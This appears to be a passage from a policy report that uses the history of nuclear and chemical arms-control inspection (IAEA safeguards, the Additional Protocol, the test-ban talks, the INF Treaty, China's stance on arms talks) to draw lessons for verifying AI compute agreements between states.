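### Fear of industrial espionage

Several industrial states without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, thought that Article III would put their companies at a disadvantage. According to von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, they objected that inspection would cost money, help industrial spies and expose confidential contracts. American and British competitors would have none of these problems.

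West Germany also worried about who the inspectors would be. The IAEA employs people from many countries, and the Germans feared that Soviet inspectors would spy on their plants. In March 1967, American officials were considering several ways to reassure them, which Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, set out for Secretary of State Dean Rusk:

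- The treaty would state that safeguards were meant to prevent the diversion of material to weapons, which would give inspectors less excuse to look into other matters.
- For exports of equipment, safeguards would apply only to the nuclear material it produced, not to the equipment itself.
- The United States would confirm in writing that West Germany could reject Soviet inspectors, and would support it if anyone challenged this at the IAEA.

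Another dispute concerned Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, which already inspected its members' plants. Rusk favoured letting the IAEA verify Euratom's safeguards. Fisher thought this was a mistake and that West Germany would accept ordinary IAEA safeguards if given the right assurances.

Fisher enclosed a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, which also suggested that the United States could invite the IAEA to inspect American peaceful nuclear facilities once inspection began in states without nuclear weapons. According to the draft, this would help overcome allied fears about espionage and harm to peaceful nuclear programmes. Officials had already consulted leading members of Congress, whose first reaction was favourable.

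### Johnson's offer

Johnson announced the offer on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards it would refuse. Once safeguards under the treaty came into force, the IAEA would be allowed to inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

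The Press reported that Johnson's offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. But with those six excluded, the United States could continue to make bombs without inspection.

The offer answered the complaint about competition. If inspectors could learn trade secrets at a German plant, they could do the same at an American one, so neither country's companies would gain an advantage. By accepting the risk itself, the American government also showed that it thought the risk was tolerable. But the offer did not make a German company less likely to lose a secret, and it left the military inequality unchanged.

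A leading AI state could make the same kind of offer by admitting inspectors to data centres that only run finished models for customers, but not to those used for frontier training. This might reassure a follower that inspection was safe for its businesses, but it would reveal little about the leader's most advanced work.

### Did the offer bring in West Germany and Japan?

Both governments joined years after Johnson's speech, but before the United States or Britain had carried out its promise.

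| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1967 | American and British offers |
| July 1968 | Treaty opens for signature |
| November 1969 | West Germany signs |
| February 1970 | Japan signs |
| March 1970 | Treaty takes effect |
| May 1975 | West Germany ratifies |
| June 1976 | Japan ratifies |
| August 1978 | British safeguards agreement takes effect |
| December 1980 | American safeguards agreement takes effect |

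West Germany and Japan therefore didn't insist on seeing inspectors in American plants first. They may have trusted the promise, which Presidents Nixon and Ford both renewed, or they may have cared more about other matters. The long delay between the offer and their ratification suggests that the offer alone did not persuade them to ratify.

Statements by the British and American governments provide some evidence that their offers to accept safeguards helped, but show only what the governments hoped to achieve. In the preamble to its agreement, Britain said it wanted to encourage states to join the treaty by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The American preamble also gives wider membership as the reason for the offer.

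Von Baeckmann wrote in 1988 that he had "no doubt" the offers gave certain countries an additional reason to accept safeguards. As evidence, he cites a paragraph in the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty. But he was an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, which had an interest in defending these inspections. West Germany may also have welcomed the offers even if it would have accepted safeguards without them.

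West Germany had other reasons to sign. It signed a month after Willy Brandt, who favoured better relations with the Soviet bloc, became chancellor. The draft memorandum Fisher sent to Rusk also proposed reassuring the Germans about supplies of nuclear fuel and giving them a veto over the use of American nuclear weapons on their territory. It predicted that these two concessions would be "strong inducements", and described the inspection offer in weaker terms.

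The offer probably made the treaty easier to defend in countries with a nuclear industry, but the evidence does not show that it changed either government's final decision.

### Nine inspected facilities

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. These closely resemble other states' agreements but impose far weaker duties.

| | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states |
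|---|---|---|
| What is open to inspection | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Whatever the state offers |
| What the IAEA inspects | All of that material | A few facilities it selects |
| Moving material to military use | Forbidden for weapons | Allowed after notifying the IAEA |
| Inspection effort in 1986 | About 7,400 person-days | About 900 person-days |

According to von Baeckmann, in 1986 the IAEA inspected three facilities each in the United States and Britain, two in the Soviet Union and one in France. The American ones were a fuel factory and two power reactors, although Johnson had offered more than 80 reactors for inspection.

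Early discussions in Vienna had suggested an inspection effort between a fifth and a third of what full safeguards in these countries would need, but the IAEA never reached that level. Much of its inspection replaced checks that the weapon states already had to accept under other agreements, so Johnson's offer doesn't account for all 900 person-days.

The main obstacle was cost. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) reports an internal IAEA estimate from the 1990s that covering all civilian nuclear activities in the five states would cost more than twice the agency's annual safeguards budget. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States estimated that covering about 875 locations in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the IAEA's existing inspections.

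For that money, the IAEA would have learned very little about the spread of weapons. It could have confirmed that a civilian reactor in Ohio was not supplying material for bombs, but the United States could legally make bombs with material from elsewhere. From 1997 to 2009, under Director General Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency took on more inspections in these states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member paid for them.

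This policy made sense for catching cheats. But Johnson had offered inspection to make the treaty fairer, and budget reviewers who consider only the value of detection will always find such inspections easy to cut.

Inspecting the leaders did have one technical benefit. At Britain's uranium enrichment plant, which used commercially sensitive centrifuge technology, the IAEA developed a "yes/no" measurement that could show whether pipes contained highly enriched uranium, the kind suitable for bombs. Inspectors could get the answer they needed without fully examining the plant. Confidential computing and similar methods for AI have the same aim.

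### The Additional Protocol

The original safeguards had a serious weakness because they concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. Inspectors could visit only certain areas of declared facilities, according to NTI (2021), a nuclear security organisation. Iraq and North Korea showed how easily a member could exploit this weakness.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It requires the state to report on more activities, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. The IAEA can also enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice in some cases, and collect environmental samples elsewhere. Traces in dust or soil can reveal work that the state did not report.

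The protocol is voluntary but becomes binding once it takes effect. NTI notes that weapon states have their own versions, and that the American one includes a national security exemption. The new inspections therefore widened the difference between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

By 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards, the full inspection that Article III requires. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India.

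A protocol lets the IAEA reach a broader conclusion about a state's nuclear material. According to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad, the agency concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states with both comprehensive safeguards and a protocol. It was still checking for undeclared activities in the other 63. For states without a protocol, the strongest finding it reported was that *declared* material had remained in peaceful use, which it concluded for 32 states.

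A reporting duty for AI training would have the same weakness if inspectors could check only declared clusters. The protocol's history suggests that the power to search for undeclared clusters is hard to add later, because each state then has a new chance to refuse.

### Brazil's two objections

Brazil is the best-documented case of a member that accepts the basic safeguards but refuses the Additional Protocol. It has given two main reasons, which need different remedies.

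The first reason is commercial secrecy. In April 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all the components of its uranium enrichment plant at Resende, citing industrial secrets. The next month its ambassador in Washington, Roberto Abdenur, said that safeguards applied at Resende and that the dispute was over how to carry them out. He wanted to balance inspection with Brazil's right to protect its technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*.

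This objection would remain even if the five weapon states destroyed every bomb, because a competitor could still copy the plant. But better inspection methods can reduce the problem. By 2015 all 25 of Brazil's nuclear facilities were under safeguards, including enrichment facilities at military sites, and inspectors made about 60 visits a year. These figures come from Brazil's report to that year's treaty conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

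Brazil's second reason is that the nuclear-weapon states should move first. Its 2008 national defence strategy says that it will accept safeguards beyond those the treaty requires only after those states have advanced towards disarmament. Brazil argues that states which have already given up the nuclear option should not have to take on new duties while the nuclear-weapon states neglect theirs. This objection would remain even if inspectors had a measuring device that revealed nothing about a centrifuge.

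Brazil's sequencing argument probably reflects both principle and a wish to protect Resende. The wish to protect Resende would help explain why the firm condition appeared only in 2008, four years after Abdenur said that Brazil was still considering the protocol. Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, which gives it more to hide. But the principle is older than the dispute at Resende. Six years before that dispute, in 1998, Brazil's Congress approved membership on the understanding that the weapon states would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate their arsenals.

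The condition is also vague. The world's nuclear arsenals are much smaller than they were in the 1980s, but Brazil evidently does not think they have shrunk enough. It has not said what would be enough, so the weapon states can't know what they would have to do to get the extra inspections.

Brazil accepted a more equal arrangement before it joined the treaty. In 1991 it and neighbouring Argentina created a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect both countries' nuclear material. They also agreed to let the IAEA inspect it. Neither country had to go first, and each could see that the other had accepted the same duties. Inspectors were already working in Brazil when it joined the NPT in 1998, so membership required little new disclosure.

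### India's refusal

India has never joined the treaty, which it considers discriminatory because five states may keep nuclear weapons while everyone else must promise never to have them. Johnson's offer could not solve this problem, since inspecting American power stations would not have changed which states were allowed nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how much the principle mattered by itself. India also had a security reason to keep its options open, because it had fought a war with China in 1962 and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government that wants a bomb will also find an unequal treaty easier to reject than an equal one. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998.

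The IAEA inspects only particular facilities and material in India, and at the end of 2024 it had similar agreements with Israel and Pakistan. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual rule against supplying countries without full safeguards. India gained much of the trade that Article IV promises to members, without giving up its weapons. This weakened the incentive to join, and states that had accepted full inspection to get the same trade had reason to feel cheated.

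### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. At the spring 2026 meeting in New York, Brazil again linked inspection to disarmament. In a statement on 1 May, it complained that the weapon states had failed to carry out their existing commitments. It asked them for regular, comparable reports on their arsenals, nuclear material and steps towards disarmament, which would in effect give them a reporting duty too.

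In its statement of 5 May 2026, Brazil said that non-proliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from the weapon states' duty to disarm, and that Additional Protocols were voluntary. It also said that it had been consulting the IAEA and ABACC since 2022 on how to verify the submarine's nuclear fuel while protecting sensitive technology. Brazil was therefore willing to negotiate over secrecy but still refused to make the protocol a general requirement.

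The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reports that negotiators repeatedly weakened the draft. They removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the conflict over Iran. Unequal inspection was not the immediate reason. States could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of the treaty or on whether to say that Iran must never have nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process.

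Sethi and Samudra (2026) put more weight on long-standing problems. They note that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, denied that any one state had blocked agreement, and they trace the members' divisions to the treaty's structure. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* blames the five weapon states for the draft's lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. This criticism and Chatham House's account could both be right, because a text without the Iran paragraph might have passed and still have offered Brazil almost nothing. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

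### Wide membership and a lasting grievance

The argument for the followers-first order is that so many states accepted it. At the end of 2024, 188 members of the treaty had safeguards agreements in force and three did not, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but notes that members have made little progress on disarmament.

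The total makes unequal inspection look more acceptable than it was. In June 2025, 99 states, more than half of those with comprehensive agreements, had a special protocol that reduces safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear activity. Inspection places almost no burden on such a country, so its membership is weak evidence of how a serious competitor would respond. West Germany, Japan and Brazil are better tests. All three joined, but West Germany and Japan took years to ratify, and Brazil waited until 1998.

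Even so, a treaty with equal inspection duties for all states might have produced much less inspection. The Soviet Union had no voluntary-offer agreement until 1985. If states without weapons had refused to admit inspectors until the Soviets did, the IAEA would have lost a decade or more of access to their nuclear industries.

Despite the grievance, about three-quarters of states with comprehensive safeguards have also accepted stronger inspection under an Additional Protocol. Some of the rest have little to inspect, and it isn't clear how many share Brazil's reasons. But their right to refuse has become part of the treaty's politics. The draft final document of the 2022 conference, as quoted by the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace, called the protocol a "sovereign decision" for each state.

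More inspection in the weapon states would probably do little to change this. Some IAEA members still ask for it, and the 2010 Review Conference called for wider inspection as far as the budget allowed. But Arms Control Wonk argues that most states without weapons care much more about disarmament than about equal safeguards. Brazil's condition fits this view, because it asks the five states to reduce their arsenals, not to admit inspectors to more power stations. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention required every member to destroy its weapons and accept inspection.

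## Inspection between rivals: the test-ban talks, the INF Treaty and China's refusal of three-way talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, but nuclear-armed rivals have to agree on what each may see of the other. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963, but succeeded for a whole class of missiles in 1987. Since 2019 China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that those two countries have far more warheads and must cut theirs first.

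### A pause in testing without inspection

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes how both governments then rushed to collect data while they could. President Eisenhower added tests to the American series that summer. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November. A future limit on AI training would give developers a similar reason to rush their largest runs before it took effect.

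The moratorium then held for almost three years. Both governments had stopped testing in the hope of agreeing on verification later, which turned out to be harder than they expected. In 1958 American scientists thought seismographs could identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. By January 1959 data from new American tests had raised this figure to about 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. The United States therefore wanted many more detection stations and inspections than the Soviets would accept.

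The Americans soon lost confidence in the talks. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon of the State Department told a White House meeting that the Soviets would not sign an acceptable agreement, and that American tactics should now aim to avoid the blame for failure. In April the United States proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which were easy to detect. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this but ten days later offered to allow a fixed number of inspections a year. The Soviets later suggested three, while the Americans asked for as many as 20.

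The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

### Seven inspections or three

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev again offered to allow two or three inspections a year. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), in its secret history of the talks, describes the offer as a political concession, since the Soviets claimed that their rivals could detect tests without inspections. The Soviets would also accept three automatic seismic stations. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain asked for seven inspections and seven stations.

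Khrushchev complained that month to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor. According to Cousins, he said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he understood that the Americans would settle for that number, but the Americans had then asked for more. American officials denied having promised to accept three.

A quota was necessary because seismographs recorded many small events that could have been earthquakes or explosions. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated in 1965 that a new network would leave about nine unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.5. If one of the nine was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they visited the right one, three inspections would have a 33% chance of finding it and seven would have a 78% chance. If three of the nine were secret tests, three inspections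 would have a 76% chance of finding at least one, and seven would be certain to.

Better seismographs could therefore replace some of the inspections. With 21 unidentified events, seven inspections would have a 33% chance of finding a single test. If better seismographs cut the number of unidentified events to nine, three inspections would give the same chance.

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't reach a compromise on inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal and required no inspections. The Soviets then withdrew their offer of two or three inspections.

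In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in a paper that three inspections a year would now detect as much as seven would have in 1963. The agency's director, William Foster, had already asked his colleagues to consider accepting the old Soviet offer if Moscow made it again. But in April the Soviet delegate at the UN Disarmament Commission had rejected technical talks, saying the obstacles were political.

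America's military chiefs would probably have opposed even seven inspections. They believed the Soviets could learn useful things from tests too small for seismographs to detect. Inspectors would not know such a test had happened, so they would have no reason to ask for a visit.

### Order, intrusiveness or trust?

Who had to act first was a minor issue in the test-ban talks, because both sides would have admitted inspectors from the same date and neither had to disarm first. They did argue over what to negotiate first. The Soviets wanted to fix the number of inspections before discussing how they would work, while the Americans didn't want to accept a number without knowing how large an area inspectors could search. Negotiators could have settled both questions together if they had been close to agreement on the rest.

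Intrusiveness was a bigger problem for the Soviets, who regarded foreign inspectors as spies, with some reason. In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. McDonnell explains that Eisenhower recognised the United States had far more to gain, because the locations of its own main military sites were already well known. The Soviets rejected the idea within two weeks. Equal access would have revealed more about the more secretive country, whether through flights or through inspections for underground tests.

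The Soviets offered three inspections because they wanted almost no foreigners on their territory. The Americans asked for seven because they mostly distrusted Soviet promises and wanted near certainty that nobody could cheat. Better seismographs could reduce the number of inspections the Americans needed, but some officials would still have worried about the smallest tests.

### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. McDonnell calls it the first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons.

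Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 by the summer of 1991. Both sides had the same inspection rights, although the Soviets had more than twice as many missiles to destroy and far more sites to open to inspectors.

| Measure | When it applied | What each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | At signature, again after the treaty took effect in June 1988, then every six months | The number and location of the other's missiles, launchers and related sites |
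| Baseline inspections | Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect | Whether the declared numbers were correct |
| Elimination inspections | Until all the missiles were gone | The destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Close-out inspections | Within 60 days of notice that a site had stopped its banned work | Whether it had really stopped |
| Short-notice inspections | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five | Current and former missile sites |
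| Factory-gate monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Vehicles leaving one missile plant in each country |

The yearly quotas were highest while the missiles still existed, and allowed each side up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. The baseline inspections came before most of the destruction, so each government could confirm how many missiles the other had before giving up most of its own. This avoided the problem of 1946, when each side had wanted the other to take the riskier step first.

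The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the long-range SS-25, which was made at Votkinsk. The SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's, so a crate leaving the plant might have held either. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived near the plant and checked shipments large enough to contain an SS-20. The Soviets got the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

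The Americans had no similar missile that could hide a banned one, so monitoring at Magna was much less useful for catching cheating. But it made the terms equal, as President Johnson's earlier offer to admit inspectors to American civilian reactors had. The INF Treaty went further because it also required the United States to destroy weapons.

### What changed in Moscow

Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race and improve relations with the West. In July 1986 his government allowed scientists working with an American environmental group to install seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site. In September it agreed that other European and North American states could inspect large military exercises on Soviet territory, and that it could not refuse these inspections.

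These decisions came before the missile treaty, so the prospect of a treaty can't fully explain them. Gorbachev also made the treaty easier to reach by agreeing in February 1987 to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from missile defence. His summit with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986 had failed because he insisted on limits to American missile-defence research.

The treaty had obvious benefits for the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did. It removed the Pershing IIs in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets in minutes. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would be defenceless if the other hid a few missiles. Because satellites had been photographing both countries for more than 25 years, inspections would reveal less than they would have in 1958.

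### Second thoughts in Washington

For decades, American governments had blamed the lack of inspection on Soviet secrecy. Early in 1987 the Reagan administration proposed very broad access, including short-notice visits to suspicious undeclared sites. Once the Soviets accepted inspection in principle, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States.

Intelligence agencies and defence companies worried that inspectors would see secret programmes unrelated to the banned missiles. European allies had to consider inspections at American bases on their territory. In August 1987 the administration dropped its demand to inspect any suspicious site. It explained that a complete ban would be easier to verify, since finding a single banned missile after the deadline would prove a violation. This was a good reason, but the administration was clearly also concerned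 about having Soviet inspectors in American factories.

The final INF Treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at sites on the agreed lists, and not at missile factories, so each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find any secret missile base. The United States might face the same choice in an AI agreement, because a right to search undeclared data centres in China would presumably also let Chinese inspectors search American ones.

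INF inspections worked for 13 years and ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and by then there were no routine inspections to help settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build missiles of this kind.

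### China and the largest arsenals

During his first term, Donald Trump began calling for nuclear talks that included China. In May 2019 China's foreign ministry said it would not take part in any three-way disarmament negotiations. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the ministry's arms-control department, said China would be happy to join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, though he evidently did not expect this to happen.

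Chinese officials have since repeated the refusal. In November 2025 a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the American demand "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible", according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025). She said that the United States had a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm. On 5 February 2026, the day the last American–Russian limits expired, a spokesman said that China would not join talks "at this stage", according to TAG24's *China says it won't join nuclear talks "at this stage"*. Mao rejected the demand again later that month and in October.

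The difference in numbers is large. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI):

| Country | Estimated warheads | Multiple of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 8.7 |
| United States | 5,042 | 8.1 |
| China | 620 | 1 |

The American total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Without these, the American stockpile in 2023 was estimated at about 3,700, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. On that count, the United States has about six times as many warheads as China.

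China's condition has been as vague as Brazil's demand for progress on disarmament before it accepts stronger inspections, but Trump recently suggested a figure. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him as saying the Chinese had offered to stop their build-up but asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, still nearly five times as many as China. If Trump's account is accurate, China is asking for much less than the equality Fu mentioned in 2020, but no Chinese official appears to have confirmed it.

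### Secrecy and the smaller force

China also argues that equal transparency would be more dangerous for a country with fewer weapons. A government deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. China had an estimated 550 strategic launchers in early 2026. If an attacker knew where they all were, it could aim two warheads at each with 1,100 warheads, fewer than the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under its last treaty with Russia. China could not use its 620 warheads to make a similar attack on all American launchers.

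Some launchers are harder to hit because they are on submarines or lorries. Commercial satellites have also photographed China's large new missile-silo fields, so inspectors would reveal little by confirming where the fields are. But they might reveal how many silos contain missiles, which China has a stronger reason to hide.

China therefore prefers to explain its intentions instead of disclosing detailed numbers. In April 2026 its foreign ministry defended the country's nuclear policy as highly transparent, according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). The ministry pointed to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its policy of keeping only a minimum force. A rival can't verify a promise about future use by counting warheads, and it may not believe the promise.

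The United States replies that China has used its exemption to build up its arsenal. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* reports a February 2026 speech in which Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of exploiting legal limits that applied only to the United States and Russia. He said China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls".

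Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from the low 600s through 2024. SIPRI estimated that the arsenal had grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. At that rate, China would pass 1,000 at the end of 2029. Trump said after his November meeting with President Xi Jinping that China would catch up with the United States within ten years. To do so, China would have to add at least 300 warheads a year if the American stockpile stayed the same.

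DiNanno's argument shows that waiting for the leaders to act has a downside, but not that the exemption caused China's build-up. China might also have expanded its arsenal because it feared American missile defences or more accurate American weapons. The growth does weaken China's case for secrecy, since a force of 1,000 warheads would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack than the roughly 300 it had in 2019.

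Other countries use China's argument when it suits them. Russia wants Britain and France included in any wider talks. Britain's ambassador replied in February that talks should concentrate on the countries with the largest arsenals, among which he included China, whose arsenal is smaller than the United States' but larger than Britain's. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that China's projected force will be far larger than Britain's or France's.

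### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026).

Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prevented the two countries from restarting them. When the limits expired, there had been no inspections for almost six years. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump declined and called for a better treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted China to be part of it. Ten months later there were still no negotiations with either country, according to the Arms Control Association's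 *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial that blames Trump for wasting the opportunity.

The dispute over small underground tests has also returned. DiNanno accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), a reporter noted that the international test-ban organisation had detected two very small seismic events in China that day but could not confidently identify their cause. Mao, speaking for China's Foreign Ministry, called the accusation groundless. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can demand one because the treaty has never taken effect.

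Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the same trip that produced the vague American and Chinese statements on AI. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date and did not mention limits on their own arsenals (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before China joined talks. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Mao had restated the old policy a month earlier.

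China may be more flexible about other kinds of disclosure. It already has an agreement with Russia to give notice of certain missile launches. It has resisted new agreements of this kind, but it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a launch-notice agreement between China, Russia and the United States. Launch notices would help prevent a government from mistaking a test for an attack, and would not reveal how many warheads China has. The Council also suggests that all three countries could voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to reach that limit, so it could accept it without reducing its forces, although the arrangement might not last without verification.

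### Why only the missile treaty brought inspectors

McDonnell concludes that nuclear rivals cooperate more easily when neither expects the other to gain an advantage, both care about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. His three detailed cases include the test moratorium but not the INF Treaty or China's refusal, though his conditions fit those two fairly well.

| | Test-ban talks | INF Treaty | Three-way talks with China |
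|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the balance | Both sides disagreed internally about who would benefit | Both kept enough other weapons to deter an attack | China fears a permanent disadvantage; the United States fears losing its lead |
| Difficulty of hiding violations | Easy for small tests | Hard for a usable missile force | Unknown, because nobody has agreed what to count |
| What inspectors would newly reveal | Parts of a closed country | Details of sites that satellites had mostly found | The size and readiness of a smaller force |
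| What leaders wanted | A ban, and increasingly to avoid blame | An agreement soon | Talks in Washington, prior cuts in Beijing |

The two American–Soviet cases offer the strongest comparison, because the same countries argued about inspection both times. The Soviets would have had equal rights under either agreement but accepted substantial inspection only in 1987, which shows that equal rights are not enough. The INF Treaty also shows that the side with more weapons can agree to larger cuts if it gets something else it wants.

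Comparing 1963 with 1987 cannot separate Gorbachev's effect from those of better satellites, a complete ban and the removal of the Pershing IIs, because all four were present only in 1987. A different Soviet leader might have rejected the same terms. Even Gorbachev might have refused inspections that exposed weapons essential to Soviet survival.

We can learn less about inspection from China's refusal, because talks have never got far enough to produce a detailed proposal. China objects to negotiating before the larger powers cut their arsenals, and might still object to inspectors afterwards. The United States could test China's stated objection by proposing a first exchange of information that required no Chinese cuts and revealed no launcher locations. If China refused that too, its demand that the larger powers cut first would look more like an excuse.

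## The Chemical Weapons Convention: one rule for all, most work for those with most weapons

China wants the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to cut them before it joins talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors on the same terms. It doesn't require any country to go first. The United States and Russia had by far the largest chemical stocks, so they had the most to declare, destroy and pay for.

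The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids reservations to its articles, so a government can't join and formally exempt itself from a duty it dislikes.

### From declaration to destruction

A new member has 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons. If it does, it must give their exact locations and a detailed inventory, list every factory that has made them since 1946, and submit a plan for destroying them. A country with no weapons and no chemical industry may never have to declare anything else.

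The possessor must then immediately open its stocks to inspectors. The inspectors count the munitions, choose some for sampling and can fit seals that show whether anyone has removed anything. From then on, the weapons may leave storage only to go to a destruction plant. Weapons factories must stop work at once and close within 90 days. Inspectors also monitor the destruction, and the possessor normally pays for both.

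The main deadlines cover weapons based on the most dangerous chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of these weapons and the United States about 28,000. If both had destroyed only the minimum, they would have had these amounts left:

| Deadline | Minimum destroyed | Russia has left | United States has left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 tonnes | 27,720 tonnes | 11,880 tonnes |
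| April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 tonnes | 22,400 tonnes | 9,600 tonnes |
| April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 tonnes | 15,400 tonnes | 6,600 tonnes |
| April 2007 | 100% | None | None | None |

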